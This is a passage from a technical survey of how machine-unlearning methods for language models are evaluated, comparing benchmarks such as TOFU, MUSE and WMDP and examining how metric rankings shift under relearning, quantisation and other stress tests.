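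The memorisation score causes this because it keeps rising as a model forgets more than the retain model. AltPO's composite and its privacy score of 0.952 imply a memorisation score of at least about 0.56, assuming that its utility is no higher than the original model's. That is well above the retain model's 0.31, yet membership-inference attacks can hardly distinguish AltPO from the retain model. So overshooting on memorisation doesn't always harm privacy, and over-unlearning can't fully explain the conflict between the two scores.

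Open-MMUnlearning has a different problem, which is that its composite score barely separates the original model from the retain model, which was retrained from scratch. Their scores differ by 0.016, while the ten methods span 0.10. Three methods, GradDiff, MIP-Editor and UNDIAL, score higher than the retain model, and three others, KL, gradient ascent and SMFA, score lower than the original model. The low rankings of gradient ascent and SMFA may be right, given how much general ability they lost.

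The five scores averaged into Forget Quality explain most of the weak separation. They are performance on forget-set tasks, the truth ratio, answer probability, and two statistical distances from a retain model. On four of the five, the original model scores *better* than the retain model. For example, its truth ratio is 0.570 against 0.452, and Chen and colleagues treat higher as better. Only answer probability clearly favours the retain model, by just enough to put it ahead overall. The original model also answers only 13.5% of the forget set's fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, compared with 12.5% for the retain model, so it had very little to forget on that test.

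SemEval published no scores for reference models, but Xu and colleagues provide a partial check. They ran the membership-inference test on the model as it was before the organisers trained it on the competition's texts, and got an AUC of 0.46, where 0.5 is ideal. That would lower its membership-inference score by 0.08 and its composite score by about 0.027, five times the gap between SHA256 and AILS-NTUA.

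Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. If every part of a composite measured closeness to the retain model, that model would come first automatically, even if the parts measured nothing useful.

For hazardous knowledge, only the original model is available as a reference, but it can still be informative. In Pan and Wang's tests with Llama-3-8B, the original model scored about 67% on WMDP's biology questions and 57% on MMLU, while NPO scored roughly 26% and 28%. If a study takes the ordinary average of WMDP error rate and MMLU accuracy, the original model gets 0.45 and NPO gets 0.51, so a model that scores near chance on both tests beats one that works normally. A harmonic mean gives 0.42 and 0.40, which narrowly reverses the order.

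## Do rankings carry over from one benchmark to another?

Most rankings so far come from TOFU, and nobody seems to have measured how well they predict results on other benchmarks. The OpenUnlearning framework supports TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues published a ranking only for TOFU.

Ataee and Triantafillou come closest to testing whether rankings carry over. They ran 12 methods on up to four models and all three benchmarks, and sorted the unlearned models into four classes by how the weights' sensitivity to different texts had changed. A model is a "no-op" if every change is below 1.5%. It is "globally destructive" if sensitivity to unrelated text changed at least 75% as much as sensitivity to the forget set or its close neighbours, whichever changed more. The other two classes depend on whether sensitivity changed more for the forget set than for its neighbours. The same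 method could fall into different classes on different benchmarks. But the classes describe the kind of change a method makes, not how well it performs, so they don't provide a ranking.

### One paper, three benchmarks

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimNPO, reports results on all three benchmarks, but not for the same methods. GradDiff is missing from the WMDP results, and RMU appears only there. Apart from the paper's own method, NPO is the only one tested on all three.

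| Benchmark and score | Gradient ascent | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forgetting** | | | | |
| TOFU (5%), forget quality (higher is better) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.79 | – |
| MUSE news, privacy leakage (0 is best) | 20.14 | 108.12 | 108.91 | – |
| MUSE news, knowledge memorisation (retain model: 33.32) | 0.00 | 31.29 | 56.93 | – |
| WMDP biology, accuracy (lower means more forgetting) | – | – | 0.26 | 0.32 |
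| **Utility (higher is better)** | | | | |
| TOFU (5%), Model Utility | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.57 | – |
| MUSE news, retained knowledge | 0.00 | 28.21 | 37.58 | – |
| MUSE books, retained knowledge | 0.00 | 0.13 | 23.71 | – |
| WMDP, accuracy on MMLU | – | – | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The three methods shared by TOFU and MUSE rank in the same order for utility every time, with NPO first, GradDiff second and gradient ascent last. Gradient ascent's last place is unsurprising, since it does nothing to protect the retain set and scores zero throughout.

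The three methods' order for forgetting reverses between TOFU and MUSE news. NPO is far ahead of the other two on forget quality in TOFU, but last on privacy leakage in MUSE news, where it is less than a point behind GradDiff. NPO also leaves most of the knowledge in the news articles intact, with a knowledge memorisation score of 56.93 compared with 62.93 for the original model. GradDiff's score is close to the retain model's.

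Both scores compare the unlearned model with the retain model, so a difference in target can't explain this reversal. However, even if the two benchmarks' rankings were unrelated, three methods would land in exactly reversed order one time in six. Gradient ascent also made the model unusable on both benchmarks.

The WMDP results don't show whether rankings carry over either. NPO causes more forgetting than RMU and lowers MMLU scores more, but without RMU results on TOFU or MUSE, we can't compare the two methods' ranking across benchmarks.

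SimNPO matches or beats NPO on every score in the table. This looks like the most consistent result in the paper, but the scores come from Fan, Liu and colleagues, who developed SimNPO. On MUSE, they tuned three of SimNPO's settings but used the benchmark's published settings for the other methods.

Combining tables from different papers doesn't help much. In the written-answer test on WMDP by Fan, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, the order for forgetting was SimNPO, NPO, GradDiff, RMU. This order correlates at −0.4 with the order of the same four methods on TOFU by Dorna and colleagues' memorisation score, and at +0.4 with the order by their privacy score. With four methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the two studies also used different models and tuning.

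### Newly taught and pretrained knowledge

Knowledge taught by fine-tuning, as on TOFU and MUSE, may respond to unlearning differently from the pretrained knowledge that WMDP tests. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in models that process images and text. They paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with identical settings, scores on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real ones fell much more slowly in both models they tested.

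They also give a theoretical reason to expect more collateral damage with pretrained knowledge. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the score on the target knowledge has to fall. Under their assumptions, the score on other knowledge must then fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The bound is positive once $\gamma$ exceeds $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, and for large $\gamma$ it grows roughly with the square of $\gamma$. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because a developer could return to the weights from before the fine-tuning. This doesn't quite describe TOFU, where the retain-set authors arrive in the same fine-tuning and would be lost as well.

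There is some evidence that methods don't all slow down equally on pretrained knowledge, which could change their ranking. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tried to recover forgotten facts by retraining on similar ones. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, less than 35% of the knowledge came back after GradDiff, while recovery remained high after RMU. This result covers only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and the paper leaves the general question open.

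In the same paper, the better method depended on the text used for unlearning. RMU did better when the text was related to the tested facts but didn't necessarily contain them. GradDiff did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions, with the training loss computed only on the answers. RMU's effect may therefore spread further beyond its training text than GradDiff's.

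If this explanation is right, GradDiff should do better on TOFU, because methods train on the same questions that the benchmark tests, and RMU should do better on WMDP, because methods train on scientific papers and code. The raw forgetting scores on WMDP can't confirm this, because GradDiff often makes the model write gibberish.

### Answer length and uneven knowledge

Answer length affects NPO and SimNPO differently. Fan, Liu and colleagues estimate the number of training steps needed to push the average token probability of an answer $y$ below a threshold $\epsilon$, at learning rate $\eta$:

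$$\text{NPO: } \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{|y|\,\eta} \qquad\qquad \text{SimNPO: } \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\eta}$$

NPO should therefore need about half as many steps for an answer twice as long, while length should make no difference to SimNPO. This estimate is rough, since it ignores NPO's comparison with the original model and assumes that log-probabilities change linearly with the weights. But it fits the TOFU results, where NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

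This suggests that SimNPO's advantage should shrink when the training texts have similar lengths. For WMDP, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens, which removes most of the variation in length. Consistent with this, SimNPO and NPO tie on forgetting in *Simplicity Prevails*'s WMDP results, though one tie is weak evidence.

How well the model knows each fact also affects the gap between methods. In another experiment, Fan, Liu and colleagues taught a model only half of a TOFU forget set and then ran each method on all of it. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had learned and 0.47 on the other half, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. Models are normally trained on every TOFU author in the same way. A model's pretrained knowledge of biology is probably much more uneven, so the gap between these methods on TOFU may not predict the gap on WMDP well.

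### Different models under the same benchmark name

Changing the benchmark usually means changing the model too. In *Simplicity Prevails*, the TOFU results use a chat version of Llama-2 7B, the MUSE results use that benchmark's own two models, and the WMDP results use Zephyr-7B. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) suggests that TOFU may be harder than MUSE because instruction-tuned models are more sensitive to further training.

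The base model may not be the main problem, however. Chew and colleagues ranked nine methods on two models, using real-world knowledge and separate settings for each method:

| Method | Rank on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rank on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal training (IDK) | 2 | 3 |
| KL | 3 | 7 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 1 |
| RMU | 5 | 4 |
| MANU | 6 | 5 |
| LLMU | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 8 |
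| NPO | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation is 0.75, and it rises to 0.93 when KL, which had almost no effect on the Qwen model, is excluded. Both are much higher than most of the correlations between metrics in earlier sections.

This order is nearly the reverse of the forget-quality ranking on TOFU. Here GradDiff is near the top and NPO is last. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Chew and colleagues subtract the average score on the forget set from the average on the retain set, which rewards a method for forgetting more than the retain model does. It also rewards GradDiff for training on the retain set, which raised some of LLaVA's retain-set scores well above the original model's. NPO's averages on the two sets were almost equal, at about 44 each on LLaVA, so forgetting did not raise its score.

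### Different methods under the same name

The implementation of NPO can also differ between benchmarks. Fan, Liu and colleagues followed the original NPO paper on TOFU and the benchmark's own version on MUSE. They found no public NPO code for WMDP, so they adapted their TOFU code. In the MUSE results described earlier, changing only how NPO protected the retain set was enough to move its privacy leakage from one extreme to the other. The comparison with RMU on WMDP is also uneven, because RMU changed only three layers while NPO changed the whole model. Fan, Liu and colleagues think this is why RMU kept more of the model's general ability.

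Tuning can reverse a ranking even on the same benchmark. On LLaVA, Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat KL at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL seemed not to work at all, but KL won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A benchmark that uses one learning rate for every method is therefore partly measuring how well that rate suits each method.

Good settings seem to carry over to some extent. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) started from settings used in earlier experiments when it moved to WMDP and MUSE. This was generally a faster way to find suitable values than starting from scratch, but each benchmark still needed a new search.

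### Small changes to the questions

If harmless changes to a benchmark's questions alter a ranking, that ranking is unlikely to hold on another benchmark. Thaker and colleagues raised this problem early, in their 2024 position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. Of the 72 papers in their survey, 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. Nearly half used one of five popular benchmarks, and those papers received over 80% of the citations. Some relied on WMDP alone, even though its creators had warned that this could give a false sense of safety.

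Thaker and colleagues joined two ordinary TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike, and one trained to refuse declined to answer either. ECO uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and corrupts them before the model processes them. In one example, it left the whole prompt uncorrupted, and the model revealed the forgotten author.

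Both methods scored well on questions about retained authors alone, but much worse on the paired questions. Gradient ascent scored lower than both at first, but its score barely changed with pairing, so the method that had seemed weakest now looked more dependable than the other two.

For WMDP, they altered the MMLU questions that measure retained knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text used for unlearning, and excluded questions where it might have been a correct answer. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy fell by 28% overall (apparently percentage points), to near chance. RMU+LAT scored below chance in every category they report. A user who mentions the virus in an otherwise harmless question could cause the same problem.

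They also showed that a method can score well without any unlearning. A filter that searched for the forgotten authors' names and replaced the answer with a refusal scored between 99.7% and 100% on TOFU's forget sets, and 100% on its retain sets. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to look for the word "college", which the testing software inserted before many MMLU questions but not before WMDP's. Without the inserted text, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing between the two classes.

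They then trained a classifier of their own on half of the test questions and compared it with published results for RMU and for SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set. The order of the three depends on the subject, even within WMDP:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 |
| Classifier (on unseen questions) | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 |
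| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| *Original model* | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |

Lower accuracy means more forgetting, so RMU ranks first on biology and cybersecurity but last on chemistry. Its chemistry score is identical to the original model's, which suggests that this RMU model was never trained to forget chemistry. But the classifier and SSD also swap places between biology and cybersecurity. A study that reports only the biology questions, as *Simplicity Prevails* does, may not show how methods rank on the rest of WMDP.

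### What later studies found

Later studies support the concern that scores are fragile. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) moved the correct answers in a multiple-choice test to option D, and GradDiff's unlearning score rose from 76.0 to 100. The model damaged by GradDiff tended to choose option A regardless of the question, so moving the answers to D made it almost always wrong. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that the amount of forgetting depended heavily on the question format for every method it tested.

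*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also took into account related facts from which a model could work out the forgotten one, which made the methods look much less effective. Among the settings that preserved most of the model's other knowledge, gradient ascent, NPO, SCRUB and NegGrad+ (a method much like GradDiff) performed similarly, and each came first in some of these settings. When methods are that close, a modest change to a benchmark could change which one ranks first.

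Researchers have acted on two of the recommendations from Thaker and colleagues, who asked for membership-inference tests and for test questions that developers can't see during training. Dorna and colleagues added membership-inference tests to TOFU. Chew and colleagues hold back part of both the forget set and the retain set, and found that scores on the training examples could look much better than scores on the unseen ones.

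Thaker and colleagues suggest concentrating on unlearning fine-tuned knowledge, because researchers can then train a retain model for comparison. Chew and colleagues think such benchmarks make unlearning look easier than it is. For hazardous knowledge, their objection seems the stronger argument, since models learn most of that knowledge in pretraining. Comparison with a retain model would precisely measure the removal of fine-tuned knowledge, which is a somewhat different task.

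### Evidence from an image competition

The best direct test of whether rankings hold when the dataset or scoring procedure changes comes from image models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition run with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The 1,121 teams started with a model trained to estimate age from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data.

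The forgetting score compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, an attacker looks at a model's confidence in the correct age group and tries to tell which kind of model produced it. The attacker's two error rates, FPR and FNR, give an estimate of how far apart the two groups of models are:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

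Here $\delta$ is a small constant. If it is negligible, the estimate is 0 for an attacker who is wrong half the time and about 2.2 for one who is wrong 10% of the time. The organisers use the strongest of many simple attacks on each photograph. They convert the estimate to points, which halve each time the estimate rises by 0.5, and average the points over all the photographs. The final score is this average multiplied by the model's accuracy relative to that of a retrained model, on both the retain set and a test set.

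The full procedure takes a great deal of compute, because each of its 20 repeated estimates needs 1,024 new original models and as many retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues compared it with versions that save compute by reusing models, and the leading methods kept the same order in all but the version that used the least compute. That version, which starts every unlearning run from a single original model, was the one used in the competition. It underrated a method called Fanchuan, perhaps because Fanchuan adds no random noise and so produced too narrow a range of models from one starting point.

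All these versions estimate the same quantity, so their agreement doesn't show that a ranking would hold under a different metric. A popular simpler metric takes the difference in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. Several methods that were nearly equal on this metric had very different forgetting scores. Sebastian, the method with the best forgetting score, lost the most when accuracy was included to measure utility, probably because it prunes 99% of the model's weights.

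Results were mixed when Triantafillou and colleagues moved the methods to FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that they had altered to resemble the face dataset in size and other properties. They tested each method with its old settings and again after light tuning. Only some of the competition's top entries still beat the established methods. Random Label, an older method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set, overtook some of them. Sebastian remained among the strongest and was by far the best with its old settings. Triantafillou and colleagues caution that more extensive tuning could change the order again.

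## How can a metric itself be tested?

When two metrics rank methods differently, the disagreement doesn't show which metric is right. To find out, researchers need to try the metrics on models they already know something about. Studies that do this use quite different tests, and each can miss certain faults.

### Scores before and after an attack

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, reasoned that a good metric should rank unlearned models in the same order before and after an attack. An attack may bring out hidden knowledge and raise the models' scores, but it should not change their ranking if the metric tracks what they know.

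They compared five metrics: exact memorisation, extraction strength, ROUGE-L, perplexity (how surprising the model finds the correct answer) and the divergence between the unlearned model's predictions and the original model's. They left out metrics that need a retain model, such as forget quality, and multiple-choice accuracy, which needs specially written questions. The test models came from two base models (Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B), three sizes of TOFU forget set and four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and refusal training). They attacked these models in four ways:

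- Jailbreaking adds wording that pushes the model to answer.
- Probing trains a simple linear decoder to read an answer from the model's middle layers.
- Relearning trains the model on the forget set for one more epoch (one pass through the data).
- Token noising replaces 5% of the tokens in the correct answer with random ones, then scores the model against the altered text.

Wang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores before and after each attack. Relearning disturbed the scores most, with ROUGE-L having the lowest correlation and extraction strength the highest. Under probing, extraction strength again had the highest correlation, while perplexity on the retained data had a negative one. Jailbreaking and token noising made less difference, and extraction strength, exact memorisation and perplexity had similar correlations. Wang and colleagues therefore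 recommend extraction strength and use it in their own procedure for comparing methods.

The case for extraction strength is weaker by their own standard. They argue that a fair attack changes a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge, so jailbreaking and probing should count for more than relearning or token noising. But extraction strength did not clearly outperform exact memorisation or perplexity under jailbreaking, so the main evidence for it is probing. They also trained the probe's decoder on all of TOFU, including the forget set, so the decoder may have learned some of the answers itself.

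A correlation also doesn't measure how much the scores change. If three unlearned models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before an attack and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after it, the correlation is 1, even though the metric greatly underestimated the knowledge left in all three models.

A few models with extreme scores can also keep the correlation high when the other models change order. If four models score 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 before an attack and 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 after it, the middle two swap places, but the correlation is still 0.94. This could matter here because gradient ascent left models with extraction strength near zero on both the forget set and the retain set, while NPO's scores stayed well above zero.

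The biggest gap in the design is that nobody knows how much any of these models has forgotten. A metric that measured only how much unlearning had damaged a model's writing might pass the test, because the most damaged models would probably still be the most damaged after an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether a weak correlation comes from the metric or from the unlearning method. They try to average out the methods' influence by pooling results from many models.

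### Models whose knowledge is known

Dorna and colleagues dealt with this gap by training models that either had or had not seen the target facts. They used Llama-3.2-1B and the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, which has 400 questions. All the models trained on the retain set. What else they trained on depended on the pool:

| Taught the target facts (30 models) | Not taught the target facts (30 models) |
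|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing else |
| The same facts in paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| The same facts as Wikipedia-style biographies | Biographies of real celebrities |

Ten models were trained on each of the six datasets, using five learning rates and saving a copy at each rate after 5 epochs and another after 10. The variety makes it harder for a metric to do well by detecting something other than knowledge. For example, a model trained on wrong answers has still learned TOFU's phrasing, so a metric that rewards familiar phrasing will score it like a model that knows the facts.

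A metric's faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here has a simple meaning. Pick one model at random from each pool, and let $m$ be the metric's score for remaining knowledge:

$$\text{faithfulness} = P\big(m(\text{taught}) > m(\text{not taught})\big)$$

with ties counting as half. A metric that guesses scores 0.5. The two pools make 900 possible pairs, so a faithfulness of 0.92 means that the metric puts about 72 of them in the wrong order. ROUGE's score of 0.79 means about 189 wrong pairs.

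For each metric, Dorna and colleagues then choose the threshold that sorts the 60 models most accurately. In the rest of the test, they count a model as unlearned on that metric if it scores below the threshold.

### Does the verdict hold?

The robustness tests use a different set of roughly 400 models, which Dorna and colleagues made with the eight unlearning methods from their TOFU comparison. They excluded models that lost more than 20% of their utility, on the grounds that nobody would use them. They also excluded models that the metric under test does not rate as unlearned, since the tests check whether that rating can be trusted.

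In the relearning test, they train each model on the whole forget set for one epoch. Even the retain model will learn something from this, so its gain is the standard:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{retain}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{retain}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{before}}},\ 1\right)$$

If the retain model's score rises by 0.15 and the unlearned model's rises by 0.30, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model's score rises twice as much as that of a model learning the facts for the first time, which suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge and that the metric had not detected it.

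The other test stores the weights at 4-bit precision. This adds no knowledge, so a score that rises afterwards was probably too low before:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearned}}^{\text{after}}},\ 1\right)$$

A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 after quantisation gives 0.8. The labels in the paper's printed formula appear to be reversed, since as written it would penalise a metric for falling after quantisation rather than for rising. Dorna and colleagues ran this test only on models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, because quantisation reverses unlearning most effectively in those models, presumably because small changes to the weights are the easiest to lose in rounding.

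The robustness score is the harmonic mean of the relearning and quantisation results, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a metric could not get a high score by doing well on only one quality. For example, a metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust, but it would be useless for distinguishing between models.

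They use quantisation and relearning to test metrics but do not propose them as everyday metrics, because both need access to the weights and some extra computing, and an outside auditor may have neither. A jailbreak prompt takes little computing and does not change the weights, so they count ROUGE under a jailbreak as a metric in its own right.

### The twelve metrics

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
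|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (knowledge version) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference: loss divided by compressed length | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
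| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE under a jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference: Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference: loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference: standardised Min-K% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranks first overall and does fairly well on every test. The truth ratio is the most faithful metric, probably because it compares true and false answers written on the same template, so familiarity with the phrasing cancels out. Paraphrased probability lacks this correction and is the least faithful. Three of the four membership-inference attacks separate the pools very well, but quantisation often raises their scores. Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on these attacks alone.

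The three tests rank the metrics differently. Across the twelve metrics, the rank correlation is about −0.33 between faithfulness and robustness, and about −0.21 between the quantisation and relearning results. With so few metrics, both correlations could be due to chance. "Robustness" therefore combines two largely separate properties, and a metric's overall rank depends on how much weight each property gets.

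This affects the memorisation score in the TOFU comparison, which uses the top four metrics here. The fourth, paraphrased probability, ranks last on faithfulness and made the top four because it scored 0.98 on relearning. It beat paraphrased ROUGE and ordinary probability by only 0.01. If the overall score were the ordinary average of faithfulness and robustness, paraphrased probability would fall to seventh and paraphrased ROUGE would take its place.

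Extraction strength and exact memorisation have much safer leads. Still, Dorna and colleagues concluded in their conference slides that no metric is truly faithful or robust and that their stress tests are not exhaustive.

Small differences in faithfulness, such as the one between 0.92 and 0.95, could also be due to chance. With 30 independent models in each pool, a score of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The models are not fully independent, because each pool contains 15 training runs saved at two points. Comparisons between metrics are somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests, because all the metrics are tested on the same models.

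### What the faithfulness test misses

All 60 models in the faithfulness test came from ordinary training, so the test included no models in which an unlearning method had suppressed knowledge. That case matters most for judging whether unlearning worked.

A model trained to reply "I don't know" may retain every fact about an author it was meant to forget, yet its ROUGE score will be low because its replies share few words with the correct answers. The taught pool contains no such model, so this failure can't lower ROUGE's faithfulness score. The other pool contains no badly damaged models, so the test doesn't show whether a metric would score gibberish as forgetting.

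Extraction strength has a related weakness, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also points out. It is sensitive to a single late mistake, so unlearning that disturbed only the last word of each answer could produce a score near zero while leaving the facts intact. Some models in the taught pool learned the facts in other wording, which tests this weakness a little, but none was trained to exploit it.

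The robustness tests partly make up for this, since suppressed knowledge may return after quantisation or relearning. But they can detect only knowledge that these two changes bring back. Dorna and colleagues expect that harder, adversarial models will be needed as metrics improve.

Dorna and colleagues also tried probing, but it provided almost no information. They decoded a hidden state from layer 11 of 16 with the output layer of a model trained on the retain set. They left the test out of the overall score because the probed models did so badly that eleven of the twelve metrics scored 0.99 or 1.00 for robustness. Probing had been one of the most revealing attacks for Wang and colleagues, who trained a new decoder for each layer they tested. The retain model's output layer may have been unable to decode the hidden states, much as logit lens misses facts that unlearning has moved.

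### Problems with the robustness scores

Each metric's robustness is measured on a different set of models, because the test keeps only the models that the metric counts as unlearned. Suppose a model has forgotten very little, and extraction strength detects this but ROUGE does not. The model is then excluded from the test of extraction strength but stays in the test of ROUGE, where its quick recovery lowers ROUGE's robustness score.

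That is a fair penalty for ROUGE's error. But the sets may also differ in which unlearning methods they contain and how strongly the models were unlearned, so a gap between two robustness scores may not come only from the metrics. A second set of results, for models that count as unlearned under all twelve metrics, would help separate these causes.

Robustness to quantisation was also lower without the utility filter. Dorna and colleagues kept the filter to match how researchers usually choose models, but it may remove some methods more often than others. In their method comparison, the chosen versions of RMU, UNDIAL and GradDiff kept only 61%, 78% and 79% of the original model's utility, all below an 80% cutoff. That utility score also included fluency, so it may not exactly match the one used in the filter.

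Over-unlearning complicates the relearning test. Suppose relearning raises the retain model's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and the unlearned model's from 0.10 to 0.40. The gains are 0.15 and 0.30, so $R$ is again 0.5. But the unlearned model starts far below the retain model and ends below it, so its larger gain could come from undoing the over-unlearning rather than from recovering hidden facts. This might partly explain the truth ratio's low relearning score, since a method can easily make a model prefer false answers, and a little training on the true ones could quickly reverse that.

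The quantisation formula uses a ratio, which may unfairly penalise metrics that can fall close to zero. If an answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, $Q$ is 0.5, although the model is still extremely unlikely to give it. ROUGE rarely gets so low, even for a model that never saw the answers. A rise in ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.43 lowers $Q$ only to 0.93, although the change is 300 times larger. This probably explains some of the gap between ROUGE's 0.93 and probability's 0.60.

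Extraction strength can also get close to zero, but it has the best quantisation score. It is based on the model's top choice for each token, so a small change in probability usually doesn't affect it.

### Could the same test work for hazardous knowledge?

Dorna and colleagues tested metrics on one small model and one set of invented authors, and they say the findings need to be extended to other settings. Extending the tests to WMDP would be difficult because the faithfulness test needs models that never learned the hazardous material, and the relearning test needs a retain model. The twelve metrics also don't include multiple-choice accuracy, the usual forgetting score on WMDP.

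Quantisation is the easiest part to transfer, because it needs only the unlearned model and some cutoff for "forgotten", such as accuracy near chance. The Qwen results from Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest quantisation alone would not be enough. Multiple-choice accuracy would get a perfect $Q$ for NPO, since it did not rise after quantisation, yet fine-tuning on unrelated tasks restored much of the knowledge.

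### Practicality, exactness and robustness

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* proposes three criteria for the situation where someone has asked a company to delete their data and wants to check the result. That person has no retain model, and the company may keep updating its model after the deletion.

Practicality is a yes-or-no question: can the tester compute the metric without a retain model? Exactness has two parts, which use the same formula on different models:

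$$\text{exactness} = 1 - \frac{|\text{score} - \text{ideal score}|}{\text{range of the metric}}$$

A metric has positive exactness if it gives the retain model the best possible score, and negative exactness if it gives the original model the worst.

Robustness means that the score stays the same after updates that have nothing to do with the forget set. The researchers try unlearning other data, fine-tuning on new data, and both together. The formula is the same, but with the score before the update in place of the ideal. Their results for Llama-2-7B, with the worst of the three robustness scores in the last column, are:

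| Metric | Needs a retain model? | Positive exactness | Negative exactness | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap (five versions) | No | 0.65–0.85 | 0.25–0.45 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | No | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy after training on half the questions | No | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Forget quality | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Privacy leakage | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
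| DCUE (the paper's own metric) | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Several of these scores follow from the metrics' definitions. Forget quality and privacy leakage compare a model with the retain model, so the retain model itself always gets a perfect score. The text-overlap metrics lose points because their ideal score is zero, which even the retain model doesn't reach.

Negative exactness also depends on how well the original model learned the data. If the ideal scores for text overlap are 0 for the retain model and 1 for the original model, the question-answering results imply actual scores of about 0.34 and 0.43. The original model had apparently learned few of the answers word for word, unlike Maini and colleagues' Llama-2-7B model, which scored 0.98. Training the original model more thoroughly would raise the same metric's negative exactness.

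Forget quality's low robustness is misleading in a different way. Forget quality is a p-value, which starts at 1 because the retain model is compared with itself. After the model unlearned other data, the p-value fell to about 0.46, but the verdict did not change because this is still far above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The robustness test measures whether routine changes disturb a correct verdict. It uses the retain model in place of an unlearned one, so an update has no hidden knowledge to bring back. The stress tests by Dorna and colleagues check for wrong verdicts, which is why ROUGE can score only 0.48 on their relearning test while text-overlap metrics score at least 0.97 on the robustness test. The exactness test is also much smaller than Dorna and colleagues' faithfulness test. For each base model, it uses one model that learned the forget set and one that didn't, compared with 30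 of each in the faithfulness test.

### How DCUE works

DCUE (Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation) replaces the retain model with the base model, the publicly released model before the company fine-tuned it on private data. The base model was trained on neither the forget set nor the retain set, so DCUE has to correct for the lack of training on the retain set.

The first step is to find the words in each answer that state the fact. GPT-4o mini turns the answer into a fill-in-the-blank question, then picks out the words that belong in the blank. The researchers checked 200 examples from each of the two datasets by hand and found that 97% were right in one and 96% in the other.

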